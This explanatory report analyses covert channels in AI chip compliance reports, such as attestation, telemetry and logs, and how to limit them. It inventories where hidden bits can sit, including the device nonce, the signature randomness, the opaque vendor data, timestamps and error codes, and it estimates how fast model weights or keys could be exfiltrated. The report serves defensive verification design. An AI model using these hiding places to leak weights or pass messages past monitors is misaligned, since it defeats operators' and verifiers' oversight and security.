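# Covert channels in AI chip governance reports and how to limit them

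## What AI chips report and how a report could leak secrets

AI chips are processors that do the heavy arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Most of those in large data centres are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. The most capable models need thousands of these chips for months at a time, so governments and researchers have come to see the chips as a way to control AI development. A rule might cap the computation that goes into one model, or require exported chips to stay in the country that bought them. One way to check compliance is to have the chips, or devices beside them, send reports to an outside party. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses reports on the quantity of computation, the way chips connect into clusters, and their location.

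The operator runs the chips and owns the secrets on them. The verifier receives the reports and checks compliance; it could be a regulator, a treaty body, a rival state or the manufacturer. The operator's secrets include encryption keys, business data and above all the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights more or less has the model. The operator therefore wants to send out only the information the rule requires, but a report could carry other information with it.

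### One attestation exchange

Attestation, a signed statement by a chip about its identity, firmware or configuration, is the best-documented kind of report because cloud customers already rely on it. Before they load anything confidential onto a rented GPU, they want evidence that the machine runs genuine, unaltered firmware. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) traces the attestation exchange on Nvidia's H100. The exchange would presumably look much the same with a regulator in the customer's place.

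Attestation relies on digital signatures. A signature is a number that a device computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this message. Nvidia burns a secret key into each GPU at the factory. The GPU uses this key to certify a second one, the attestation key, which it uses to sign its reports. The checking software first collects a chain of five certificates that links the attestation key to Nvidia. It uses its own stored copy of the top certificate, since a tampered driver could supply a fake, and checks with an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

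The checking software then challenges the GPU by generating a nonce, a random number used only once, and sending it to the GPU. Nvidia's GPUs use a 32-byte nonce, according to Intel, whose attestation service also handles Nvidia chips. The reply must contain the same nonce, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

The reply has 64 records, each holding a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. A hash is a short string of fixed length that a standard formula computes from a file of any size. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. Nvidia (2025) lists a 384-bit hash for its network devices. If the GPU's records use the same length, the 64 hashes total about three kilobytes. The reply also contains the signature and what Gu and colleagues describe as an opaque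 block, which identifies the driver and firmware versions. The checking software verifies the signature, downloads Nvidia's list of correct hashes for those versions, and compares them with the hashes in the reply. The GPU fails the check if any hash doesn't match.

This procedure leaves little room for choice because the challenger picked the nonce and the hashes have to match a list made beforehand. The opaque block and the signature leave more room. Common signature schemes use a random number that the signing device generates itself, which makes possible what cryptographers call a subliminal channel.

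### Heartbeats, logs and telemetry

A heartbeat is a short message sent at regular intervals, and its main content is that it arrived. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the internet engineering community's reference architecture for attestation, describes a related mechanism, a protected timer that forces a machine to reboot when the timer stops receiving fresh attestation results. Even if every heartbeat contains the same bytes, its arrival time can vary, so a slightly late or missing heartbeat gives the receiver information.

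Usage logs record what the chips did over some period. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) notes that cloud companies' billing records already contain most of what such a log would need: chip-hours, chip types, network layout, power draw and bandwidth. The H100 itself has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic to other chips. Ansari considers these counters a weak basis for enforcement because engineers built them for debugging and firmware can access them. Anyone who can alter a counter can also leak secrets by encoding them in its values.

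Telemetry is a stream of measurements such as temperature, power and utilization, perhaps one every second. The verifier knows in advance what a healthy attestation should contain, but not what telemetry or a log should contain. It asks for these reports because nobody outside the data centre knows, for example, how many chip-hours the operator used on Tuesday or how warm chip 4,117 was at noon.

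### Stated, inferred and hidden

A report's format defines its open content. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the results that software produces when it checks an attestation, including whether the nonce matched, whether the signature was valid, the driver version, the hardware model, a device identifier, and whether secure boot and debugging were on. In the current version, 20 of the 31 entries for each GPU have only two possible values. Such an entry can hold at most one bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each additional bit doubles the number of messages that can be distinguished, so ten bits can distinguish 1,024.

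A reader can also infer things that aren't in any field of the report. Ansari cites software that recognized AI training with 95% accuracy, across ten model designs, from indicators such as power consumption, network bandwidth and core utilization. That result came from cooperative settings. Nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who disguise their work, and power readings alone cannot distinguish training from, for example, a climate simulation. Still, a competitor may also learn from utilization figures required for another purpose when a large training run began and how long it lasted, even though the figures are accurate and no one has tampered with anything. Engineers use the term "side channel" for a physical or timing effect that gives information away like this, whether or not anyone intends it.

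Hidden data is different because somebody puts it there. Suppose a sensor reads 61.4 degrees and the firmware reports 61.5, a difference too small for an auditor to call wrong. If the sender and receiver have agreed that an odd last digit means 1 and an even one means 0, each reading carries one hidden bit. The operator can read every report in full and see only plausible temperatures. At one reading per second, the channel carries 86,400 bits a day.

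Butler Lampson coined the name for this, "covert channel", in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). Lampson imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program passes none of it to its owner. Blocking files and messages is not enough, because the program could vary how heavily it loads the computer, and its owner could watch the load from another program on the same machine. Lampson used "covert" only for channels like this, which were not meant to carry information. He put legitimate outputs in a separate category, with the example of a bill that the owner has to receive and whose amount the program could use to encode data. A usage report from an AI chip closely resembles this bill. Later writers used "covert channel" for both categories, and that wider sense is the useful one here.

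### Who might hide data

The verifier or the manufacturer could use the reporting hardware or firmware to spy on the operator, sending out the operator's secrets inside reports that the operator has to let through. The receiver needs no accomplice because it already gets the reports. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for verification features built into chips. O'Gara and colleagues say that any mechanism must keep chip owners' intellectual property from leaking.

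Operators cannot easily rule spying out by inspection. The only open-source part of Nvidia's system is a driver component, the GPU kernel module, and Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct much of the rest from patents, talks and experiments. They could not even settle which processor on the chip produces the attestation report: Nvidia's patents point to one and a company presentation to another. A developer who could write out the exchange step by step still had to ask on Nvidia's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*

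Confidential computing, the set of chip features that includes attestation, does not help much with this. It is designed to protect against a dishonest cloud administrator or a hacker who controls the host machine, and it assumes that the manufacturer's own security processors are trustworthy. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) points out that if code inside the protected area sends the data to another server, confidentiality is lost even though nobody has broken the encryption. An attestation can show that the approved code is running, but not that the code is harmless. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing the hardware the biggest problem.

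The other possibility is smuggling. The facility is monitored, either under a treaty or because the operator guards its weights well, and most ways to get data out are closed, but the rules require the reporting link to stay open. An operator might use the link to move weights, or the results of an undeclared training run, to an unmonitored site. A bribed employee or malware inside the facility might use it to steal from the operator. Smugglers need some influence over what the reports contain or when they are sent. They may be able to get it without touching the reporting device, since changing the chips' workload changes the utilization figures. They also need someone on the network path or inside the verifier's organization to read the reports.

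Several safeguards work against both. Shorter reports, fixed formats, fixed sending times and a slow link all shrink the channel, whoever is sending. So does a device on the link that both parties have inspected.

But the operator's and verifier's interests conflict elsewhere. An operator afraid of spying wants to read each report before it leaves, and perhaps hold it for a day. The verifier wants reports promptly, because an operator with time to study them might learn to fake them or drop the unfavorable ones. Encryption stops outsiders on the network from reading reports, but it also stops the operator from seeing what its own chips are sending. The level of detail is probably the hardest to settle, because finer logs help the verifier catch more violations, but each extra digit leaves more room to hide data.

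### The H20 dispute

Suspicion of this kind has already disrupted the chip trade. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company sold to Chinese customers. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the "security risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the chip and hand over supporting material, according to the official statement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). The statement pointed to American lawmakers who wanted tracking features in exported chips (a bill called the Chips Security Act was before Congress). It also cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia's "tracking and positioning" and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature, which Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks*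 (2025) also reports.

The regulator's published complaint was that someone abroad might locate the chips or switch them off, not that they might steal data, and it included no technical evidence. The concern about data theft came from China's Ministry of State Security. Geopolitechs reports that ten days earlier the ministry had warned, in general terms, that foreign-made chips and devices might contain backdoors that would let a manufacturer order them to collect chosen data and send it back.

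Nvidia denied everything the same day, with a spokesperson telling AP that its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. Nvidia's longer blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argues on engineering as well as reputational grounds that a built-in remote control would help hackers. It cites as evidence the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government encryption chip with built-in access for the authorities, in which researchers soon found basic flaws. The post defends monitoring software as long as customers run it knowingly and by choice. But on 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States must run its Fleet Intelligence monitoring tool, according to 박 (2026), *엔비디아, 中 AI칩 우회로 차단…"위치 확인 의무화"*.

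Nvidia's denial did not satisfy Beijing. A commentary in the state-run People's Daily demanded "convincing security proofs", according to Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), citing unnamed sources, reported that by 12 August the authorities had sent notices to a range of firms discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government work. The German broadcaster DW's *消息人士：中国海关不允许英伟达H200芯片入境* describes H20 sales to China as effectively barred from that August on. Security may not have been Beijing's only or main motive, since it also wants to build up its own chipmakers and wanted an advantage in trade talks. No public evidence shows that an H20 leaked anything, but it is hard to say what proof Nvidia could have offered, because outsiders cannot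 inspect most of the firmware.

### Adversaries who fear being caught

Nvidia had a lot to lose from a real backdoor, and cryptographers have a model for parties in that position. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) introduced the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. Most earlier work assumed either a "semi-honest" party, which follows the protocol but studies what it receives, or a "malicious" one, which will do anything. Security against semi-honest parties alone is often too weak, but protocols that withstand malicious ones are often too slow or computationally demanding to use. A protocol is secure against covert adversaries with deterrence factor ε if honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε.

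A standard deterrence argument, cruder than their definitions, shows how even a small chance of detection can deter cheating. Suppose cheating brings a gain of G if undetected and a loss of L if detected, and the chance of detection is ε. Cheating is worthwhile on average only if (1 − ε)G is larger than εL, that is, if ε is below G/(G + L). When the loss is nine times the gain, a detection chance of just over one in ten is enough to make cheating a losing choice on average.

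Narrow channels help the defender because someone who can hide only a few bits per report has to cheat in hundreds of reports to leak anything valuable. If an audit has a 1% chance of catching each doctored report, independently of the others, the chance of catching at least one of 500 is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. A reporting system can therefore tolerate a small channel, which may be impossible to eliminate, if using it for long is risky enough.

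The argument works only if cheating leaves a trace. If the sender hides data in a number that is supposed to look random, and encrypts the data so that it does, an audit of the reports alone may have no chance of catching it, even if repeated 500 times. The assumption that audits are independent can also fail, because an audit that misses a trick once may miss it every time. Detection must also have consequences for the cheater, and it may not if a manufacturer can plausibly blame the anomaly on a firmware bug.

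The model also doesn't fit every adversary. It fits a chipmaker with customers worldwide well, and the H20 affair suggests that even suspicion is expensive for such a company. But detection is little threat to a thief who needs the weights only once and will be gone by the time of the audit, or to a government that already expects a conflict. For them L is close to zero and the required ε is close to one, so the defence has to be a channel too narrow to carry what they want.

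## How many leaked bits would matter

The acceptable capacity of a reporting channel depends on the secret it could leak. A channel that takes forty years to leak a large model can leak an encryption key in a single report. The operator and the verifier should therefore agree on a leakage budget, the number of hidden bits they will tolerate per period, before anyone designs a report format.

### Secrets by size

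A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 5.6 × 10¹¹ bits, or 70 gigabytes. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) uses a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, as a stand-in for OpenAI's GPT-4. That model takes up 2.88 × 10¹³ bits.

A thief doesn't need all of those bits. AI companies already compress models two- to fourfold to run them more cheaply, but those models have to work right away. A thief can compress a model further and repair the damage later with extra training. Brown and colleagues split each layer's weights into small groups, replaced each group with the closest entry in a short codebook, did the same with the remaining errors, and then retrained the reconstructed model. This shrank a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15. Its score on MMLU, a standard knowledge test,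 fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%, and the retraining used about 0.01% as much text as the original training.

The paper also says 100-fold compression is possible with minimal losses, but the evidence for that is weaker. A 7-billion-parameter model, which got far less retraining, lost 22 points at 1.5 bits per parameter. For a 70-billion-parameter model, Brown and colleagues measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals but did not fully test how well the model worked. One bit per parameter seems a reasonable planning figure, which would make the 70-billion-parameter model 7 × 10¹⁰ bits.

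Sometimes only part of the weights is secret. Many operators start from a public model and adapt it, often with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which stores the change to each large table of weights as the product of two thin tables. For a table of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers and a typical width of 16, the thin tables together hold 262,144 numbers, 1/256 of the 67 million in the full table. At that ratio, the secret part of a 70-billion-parameter model is about 2.2 × 10⁹ bits.

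A training recipe is far smaller. It consists of the code, settings and data choices that would let a competitor train a similar model. The *Threat model* page of the *SL5 Standard*, a 2026 set of security requirements for AI data centres, lists such research and software as critical assets, along with the models themselves. A recipe that fills one megabyte, about as much text as two novels, is 8 million bits. It also compresses well. Methods that use a language model to predict the next word shrink ordinary text to about a tenth of its size, according to *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026).

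The smallest secrets are at most a few hundred bits long. A modern encryption key is 256 bits, and the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a large training run has started, is one bit.

### Time to leak

The time a sender needs to leak a secret is

T = S / (N × r × b)

where S is the size of the secret in bits, N the number of chips that send reports, r the number of reports each chip sends per unit of time, and b the number of hidden bits in each report. Brown and colleagues use a formula of the same form for weights hidden in a chatbot's answers.

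Suppose each report hides 384 bits, as many as a dishonest device can fit into the random part of one common kind of digital signature. A chip that reports once a minute sends 1,440 reports a day, which carry 552,960 hidden bits. It would need about a million days, or 2,800 years, to send the 70-billion-parameter model. A single chip is therefore too slow to threaten the weights, but 100,000 chips working together would need only 10 days, or 40 years if each reported once a day.

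| Secret | Size in bits | 1 chip, one report a minute | 100,000 chips, one report a minute | 100,000 chips, one report a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits | 2.88 × 10¹³ | 140,000 years | 1.4 years | 2,100 years |
| Weights, 70 billion parameters at 8 bits | 5.6 × 10¹¹ | 2,800 years | 10 days | 40 years |
| The same model at 1 bit per parameter | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 350 years | 30 hours | 5 years |
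| LoRA changes to a public model | 2.2 × 10⁹ | 11 years | 1 hour | 2 months |
| Training recipe, 1 megabyte | 8 × 10⁶ | 2 weeks | next report | next report |
| Encryption key | 256 | next report | next report | next report |
| Yes or no | 1 | next report | next report | next report |

The columns for 100,000 chips show close to a worst case, in which every chip can reach the weights and each sends a different part. In a data centre that many customers share, perhaps 1,000 of the 100,000 chips hold the model, and the leak would take almost three years instead of 10 days. The processor that signs the reports may have no access to the memory where the weights are. Malicious firmware would also have to recognize the weights and divide them among thousands of chips without obvious coordination, and the receiver would have to collect nearly all the reports and put the parts in order. This is much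 easier for an operator smuggling out its own model, because it knows where everything is and can assign the parts in advance.

A defender could also keep altering the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so that parts leaked on different days don't fit together. Brown and colleagues tested this and found that a thief could easily undo the changes to a single layer, but rebuilding a whole model this way looked much harder.

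A longer leak is also riskier for the thief. If the daily chance of detection is p, a leak that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. Brown and colleagues assume that p is 0.1%. A thief who needs 10 days then succeeds 99% of the time, one who needs five years succeeds 16% of the time, and one who needs 40 years has a chance of less than one in a million. But 0.1% is a guess and may be far too high for data disguised as random numbers.

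### From secret to budget

To set a limit on leaked bits, the parties can choose a secret, decide how long it must stay safe, and divide its size by that time. Suppose the operator wants to protect the 70-billion-parameter model for three years, after which newer models will have made it much less valuable. The compressed weights are 7 × 10¹⁰ bits and three years is 1,095 days, so the whole facility may leak at most 64 million bits a day, or about 740 bits per second. Divided among 100,000 chips, that is 640 bits per chip per day, so each chip can send only one signature with 384 hidden bits a day. Ignoring compression and using the 8-bit size would have allowed thirteen.

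The budget has to cover the whole facility because a small leak from each chip can add up to a large one across many chips. It should also count leaks through other channels, such as the answers that models give to customers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) estimates how much an operator could hide in those answers, assuming a checker re-runs the models to confirm them. Computers don't reproduce such calculations exactly, so the checker has to tolerate small differences, which leave room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token (a word or part of one). With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, this comes to 40 megabits per second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days.

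That figure is for the worst case, in which every chip is fully busy and the operator controls all the answers. It is about 60 times the 640 kilobits per second that 100,000 chips could hide in signatures sent once a minute. The reports may therefore be a minor part of the problem for a data centre that serves the public. They matter most at a closed site, where the reporting link may be the only way to send data out.

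### Limits on outgoing data

AI companies have begun to use the size of weights as a defence. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post by Ryan Greenblatt, pointed out that weights are far larger than most files people want to protect, such as emails or source code. If a data centre can send out only a limited amount of data, nobody can steal more than that, no matter how they broke in.

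Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* (May 2025) describes limits of this kind on the company's own systems. Anthropic restricts the rate of outbound traffic, and its systems can block suspicious transfers when they detect unusual bandwidth use. The company expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make theft before detection very difficult, so it evidently did not think they were that low yet.

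*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) goes further, calling for hardware that physically caps how much data can leave the area where the weights are kept. The standard is meant to withstand the world's most capable state hackers. The operator sets the cap according to the size of the model and the threat it expects. According to the standard, a cap doesn't work if the model is not much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and the operator then needs other controls.

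Compression makes weights easier to steal, but a defender can also compress the legitimate traffic and set a lower cap. Rinberg and colleagues argue that compression helps defenders overall, since text generally compresses better than weights. Compliance reports contain much less data than customer traffic anyway, so their cap can be much lower.

### Small secrets

Halving the leak rate doubles each of the times in the table, but that helps only if the time was already long. Rate limits alone would keep a 256-bit key safe for three years only if the whole facility leaked no more than one bit every four days. No system with thousands of reporting chips is likely to get that low. Cankaya and colleagues consider it "likely futile" to try to stop even single bits. They estimate that an operator could send about a kilobit a day, enough for almost four keys, just by faking hardware failures and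 choosing when each one interrupts an answer.

The thief can succeed without the whole key, because each leaked bit halves the number of possible keys that remain. After 128 bits of a 256-bit key have leaked, 2¹²⁸ possibilities remain, far too many to try. After 200 bits, 2⁵⁶ remain, or about 7 × 10¹⁶, and a well-funded attacker can search through that many.

A leaked key can also expose a much larger secret. Operators routinely encrypt weights before storing backups or moving them between sites, and the *SL5 Standard* requires encrypted physical media for transfers too large for the capped link. Someone who copies such a disk, or records the encrypted traffic, can't use the 70 gigabytes of data without the key. But the key is about two billion times smaller than the model and fits into one signature with 128 bits to spare, so a thief can get the model even if the rate limit works as designed.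 If the operator discovers the leak and changes the key, the change protects only future copies.

Small secrets such as keys therefore need different protection. The operator can keep keys in hardware that the reporting device cannot read, which makes them harder to leak. The operator can also limit how much a leaked key can unlock by changing keys often and using separate keys for separate files.

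The value of a few bits of ordinary knowledge is less clear. Rinberg and colleagues had a small model send ten yes-or-no questions to a much stronger one about a problem the small model had got wrong. With ten bits of answers, the small model corrected 23% to 72% of its mistakes on the easier tests, counting only problems the stronger model could solve. It corrected 19% to 67% when it answered its own questions, with no outside information, so most of the improvement came from rethinking the problem. The largest gain from the outside answers on these tests was about nine percentage points, in geometry. This evidence suggests that leaked bits are far more dangerous when they form a key than when they serve as hints.

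### The Orange Book

In the 1980s, the US government faced the problem Lampson had described, because its computers held classified files and served users with different clearances. In 1983 the National Computer Security Center published criteria for judging such machines, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, commonly called the Orange Book. The Department of Defense adopted them as a standard in 1985.

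The Orange Book classed covert channel rates above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and a machine that leaks data as fast as it displays data can hardly be called secure. The book considered rates below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings, because closing the slowest channels would have made the machines worse for legitimate users. It also called for systems to be able to record the use of channels faster than 0.1 bits per second wherever possible, so that administrators could detect a serious leak.

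Ten years later, Gligor (1993) criticized these numbers in the Center's own guide, *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, writing that no specific policy justified them and that the right limit depends on what the machine is protecting. One of the guide's examples is a system that holds up to 10,000 satellite images of about 2 million bits each. Gligor considered a channel of 10,000 bits per second tolerable there, because it would leak up to 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection, and an audit would very probably catch anyone who used it for long. The other example is a system that creates 64-bit keys, each valid for an eight-hour session. A channel of 0.1 bits per second, a rate that could be ignored under the Orange Book, would leak a key in under 11 minutes. Here Gligor suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second, one five-millionth of the rate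 considered tolerable for the images, so that a key would expire before all of it leaked.

That method is still much more useful than the Orange Book's numbers. A chip that hides 384 bits in one report a day leaks 0.004 bits per second, which is low enough to ignore by the Orange Book's thresholds. But 100,000 such chips leak 444 bits per second, which is high by the same thresholds. Gligor told designers to count channels together when a sender can use several at once, and for AI chips this step has the largest effect on the estimate.

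### Kilobits per second

*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a paper on AI treaties from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, would accept a few kilobits per second of side-channel leakage, thousands of times the Orange Book's 1 bit per second. It considers a monitored data centre whose operator is a covert adversary. The verifier watches the cables, and the operator might try to get data around them by radio, sound or the power lines.

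MIRI argues that cheating on a treaty takes a lot of data. Chips that train a model together normally exchange huge amounts, so a few kilobits per second are useless for adding hidden chips to a training run, and close to useless for running a model across several sites. Leaking the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model at 5 kilobits per second would take more than three years. Accepting this much leakage makes the defences far cheaper. MIRI estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% as much as the chips they guard, but the estimate comes from three weeks of research and nobody has built the system.

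Compressed to one bit per parameter, the same model would leak in about five months instead of three years. The tolerance is also safe only as a limit for the whole site. MIRI discusses limits for individual racks or for groups of eight racks, which hold 576 chips. A site with 100,000 chips has about 170 such groups, and if each leaked 5 kilobits per second past the outer fence, the uncompressed weights would have leaked in about a week.

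With that correction, it suits smuggling by the operator quite well. The operator already knows its own keys and training recipe, and its engineers can carry the recipe out in their heads. The operator needs a covert channel only for things too big to take out any other way, which a low rate blocks. It also has to avoid detection for as long as the transfer lasts. The main exception is a hidden computation with a small result. Cankaya and colleagues consider this the main risk that remains once a site has closed its faster channels, because an undeclared job might run for weeks and produce an answer of a few hundred bits. They would deal with it by checking what the chips compute.

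The tolerance is poorly suited to leakage to a rival state. A rival does not have the keys or the recipe, and at 5 kilobits per second it could receive a key in a twentieth of a second and the recipe in under half an hour. Detection also helps less here, because catching a spy does not undo the leak of a key, whereas an operator caught smuggling may lose the benefits of the treaty before it has moved anything useful.

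MIRI's study is mostly about the first danger and says in a footnote that monitoring must not expose the operator's confidential information. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on the same kind of treaty, covers both dangers and sets a different standard for each. It accepts evasion by the operator if it is "too small to be consequential", but doesn't define how small that is. For the operator's secrets, it requires that monitoring not make the site less secure. A reporting link that leaks 5 kilobits per second to a foreign government would fail that test at any well-guarded site, even if the weights were safe.

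## Finding the places in a report where data can hide

A leakage budget is useful only if the parties know every place where a report could carry hidden data. One overlooked field can hold more than all the others combined. The operator can build a complete inventory in five steps:

1. Record every message in a real exchange, in both directions, including errors and retries.
2. Mark each field as fixed, recomputable or free. A field is fixed if the standard or the request allows only one value. It is recomputable if the operator can work out the right value, or look it up in a list that existed before the exchange. Everything else is free, including anything undocumented.
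3. Count the values that each free field could take without looking wrong. A field with 2ⁿ such values can hide n bits.
4. Do the same for everything that isn't a field, such as a message's length and the moment it leaves.
5. Trace which parts of the chip can influence each of these.

If the concern is that the operator might smuggle data, the verifier has to do the marking, and its results may differ from the operator's. For example, an operator can check a total of chip-hours against its own records, but the verifier may have nothing to compare it with.

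### An attestation report, field by field

Nvidia's chips attest using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a format from the industry standards body DMTF. DMTF's *SPDM Specification* defines the message in which a device reports on its firmware and settings. The table follows version 1.4 of the format but assumes the algorithms that Nvidia lists for its network devices, which still use version 1.1. Those algorithms produce 384-bit hashes and signatures based on a 384-bit elliptic curve.

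| Field | Size in bytes | Status | Bits it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's nonce (in the request) | 32 | Fixed | 0 |
| Certificates (in a separate message) | Varies | Fixed once the operator has a copy | 0 unless they change |
| Version and message type | 2 | Fixed | 0 |
| Reserved byte | 1 | Fixed | 0 |
| Certificate slot and change flag | 1 | Partly free | 1 |
| Number and length of measurements | 4 | Recomputable | 0 |
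| Hashes of firmware and settings | 48 each | Recomputable | 0 |
| Manifests and informational text | Up to about 65,000 each | Free, if present | Up to about 520,000 each |
| Device's own nonce | 32 | Free | 256 |
| Opaque vendor data | Up to 1,024 | Free where undocumented | Up to 8,192 |
| Context copied from the request | 8 | Fixed | 0 |
| Signature | 96 | Partly free | 384 |

Requiring reserved bytes to be zero keeps data out of them only if somebody checks. Receiving software may ignore a reserved byte, which can then hide eight bits. A device can also hide data in the change flag, which reports that its measurements have changed, that they haven't, or that it doesn't look for changes. When nothing has changed, nobody outside can show that either of the last two answers is wrong, so the choice between them can hide one bit.

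The inventory has to include requests, because the verifier can use them to send data into the chip. The nonce and the context field give the verifier 40 bytes per request, enough to specify which secret malicious firmware should send next. The nonce can't carry data out of the chip, because the signature covers the request as well as the reply.

Hashes are safe if each record has only one correct value, because Nvidia's list predates the exchange and the correct values therefore cannot depend on the operator's secrets. An Nvidia advisory describes an exception. The company repairs some GPUs by permanently switching off faulty memory channels, which changes their measurements and can make an untampered chip fail attestation. If the list allows two values for a record, the record can hide one bit, unless the operator knows which value belongs to which chip.

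An operator can also confirm that a hash matches the expected value without knowing what the hash covers. *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* reports that verification still passed after a developer loaded a modified driver component.

Like the hashes, certificates from the factory are harmless because they were made before the secrets existed. But a GPU certifies its own attestation key, and DMTF allows for devices that regenerate some of their certificates. Each new certificate has a new signature and can include free text about the device, so the operator should save the certificates and compare them byte by byte at every exchange.

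The device's own nonce is the field people are most likely to overlook. DMTF included it so that a requester cannot dictate everything the device signs. Otherwise, an attacker could get the device to sign a message of the attacker's choice. Every reply must include the nonce, even if the reply is unsigned. Nvidia's published list of checks includes the verifier's nonce but not the device's, and it's hard to see what a check on the device's nonce could test, because any 32 bytes are as plausible as any others.

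The nonce and the signature can together hide 640 bits per report, which is a chip's entire daily budget for keeping a 70-billion-parameter model safe for three years. A full opaque block raises the total to about 8,800 bits, enough for 100,000 chips sending one report a day to leak the compressed model in 79 days. The operator can check the driver and firmware versions in that block, but should assume the rest can hide data until the manufacturer documents it. The operator also needs to enforce the block's 1,024-byte limit, which DMTF only recommends.

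DMTF advises requesters to complete a separate challenge before requesting measurements, so the exchange also includes a challenge reply with its own nonce, opaque block and signature.

### Length, order, timing and errors

A device that fills its opaque block with zeros can still hide ten bits in the block's length if it can set that length freely, because there are 1,025 possible lengths.

The order of items can hide more data. SPDM requires measurements in ascending order of their index numbers. Without that rule, a device could arrange 64 records in 64! ways, which is enough to hide 296 bits without changing any record. Likewise, a device that collects reports from 100,000 chips and can forward them in any order could hide about 1.5 million bits per round, or 15 per chip.

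If the schedule is loose, the sender can hide data in its choice of when to send a report. If a report can be sent at any time within a minute and the receiver can measure milliseconds, the sender has 60,000 times to choose from, enough to encode almost 16 bits before allowing for network delays. The sender can also signal by withholding a report, much like the faked hardware failures that Cankaya and colleagues warn about.

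Error messages can hide data and deserve more suspicion than they usually get. An SPDM device can reply that it is busy, that it has failed internally, that an unspecified error has occurred, or that it needs more time. An outsider can rarely check which is true, so the choice among these four replies can hide two bits. A device that asks for more time also picks a waiting period and a one-byte token. Manufacturers can also define their own errors, with up to 32 bytes of extra data. In the challenge exchange, the signature doesn't cover requests for more time, so an archive of signed messages would not contain them, and the inventory has to start from recorded traffic instead.

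### Logs and sensor readings

An attestation report has the same layout every time, so the operator has to analyse it only once. A log has no fixed length, and its contents depend on what happened, so there may be no correct version to compare it with. Free text is the worst part, because software can describe the same fault in several ways and the choice of wording can hide data.

Timestamps are a less obvious place to hide data. If a log records events to the microsecond and an auditor can confirm only the second, the last six digits can take a million values, enough to hide about 20 bits per entry. A chip that logs 1,000 events a day could hide 20,000 bits in timestamps alone, 31 times its budget of 640 bits.

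Sensor readings can also hide data. The amount depends on how much more precise the report is than the auditor's knowledge. Suppose a chip reports its temperature to a tenth of a degree, and a second thermometer can confirm it to within one degree either way. The auditor then can't rule out any of 21 values, so each reading can hide about 4.4 bits, or about 380,000 bits a day at one reading per second. The last digit of a real sensor reading is mostly noise, so unusual values there attract little attention.

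Cankaya and colleagues class precise timestamps, GPU temperatures, fan speeds and power readings with nonces as data that nobody can verify. The gateway they propose for AI data centres overwrites free fields in network headers but leaves this data unchanged because it can't know the right values. They propose that the rules limit how much of it may leave the data centre. Since the gateway keeps hashes of all outgoing traffic, they consider such a limit trivial to check. That seems right for the amount of data, but checking the amount doesn't show what the permitted data contains.

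An accurate reading can also carry hidden data. A program can encode data in the chip's temperature by working the chip hard for one minute and letting it idle the next. The temperature actually rises and falls, so a second thermometer would confirm every reading. The operator has to look inside the chip to find these channels.

### The shared resource matrix

A May 2026 lecture in UC Davis' *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* covers four methods for finding covert channels. Noninterference analysis checks whether the receiver would see anything different if the sender acted differently. Information flow analysis follows data through the code. Covert flow trees work backwards from a successful leak to the operations that could produce it. The fourth method, the shared resource matrix, is the easiest to apply on paper.

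*Shared Resource Matrix Methodology*, by Richard Kemmerer, introduced a method for finding covert channels in 1983. The analyst makes a table with a row for every attribute of every shared resource and a column for every operation. An R means the operation reads the attribute or depends on it, and an M means the operation modifies it. A row with both an R and an M is a possible channel.

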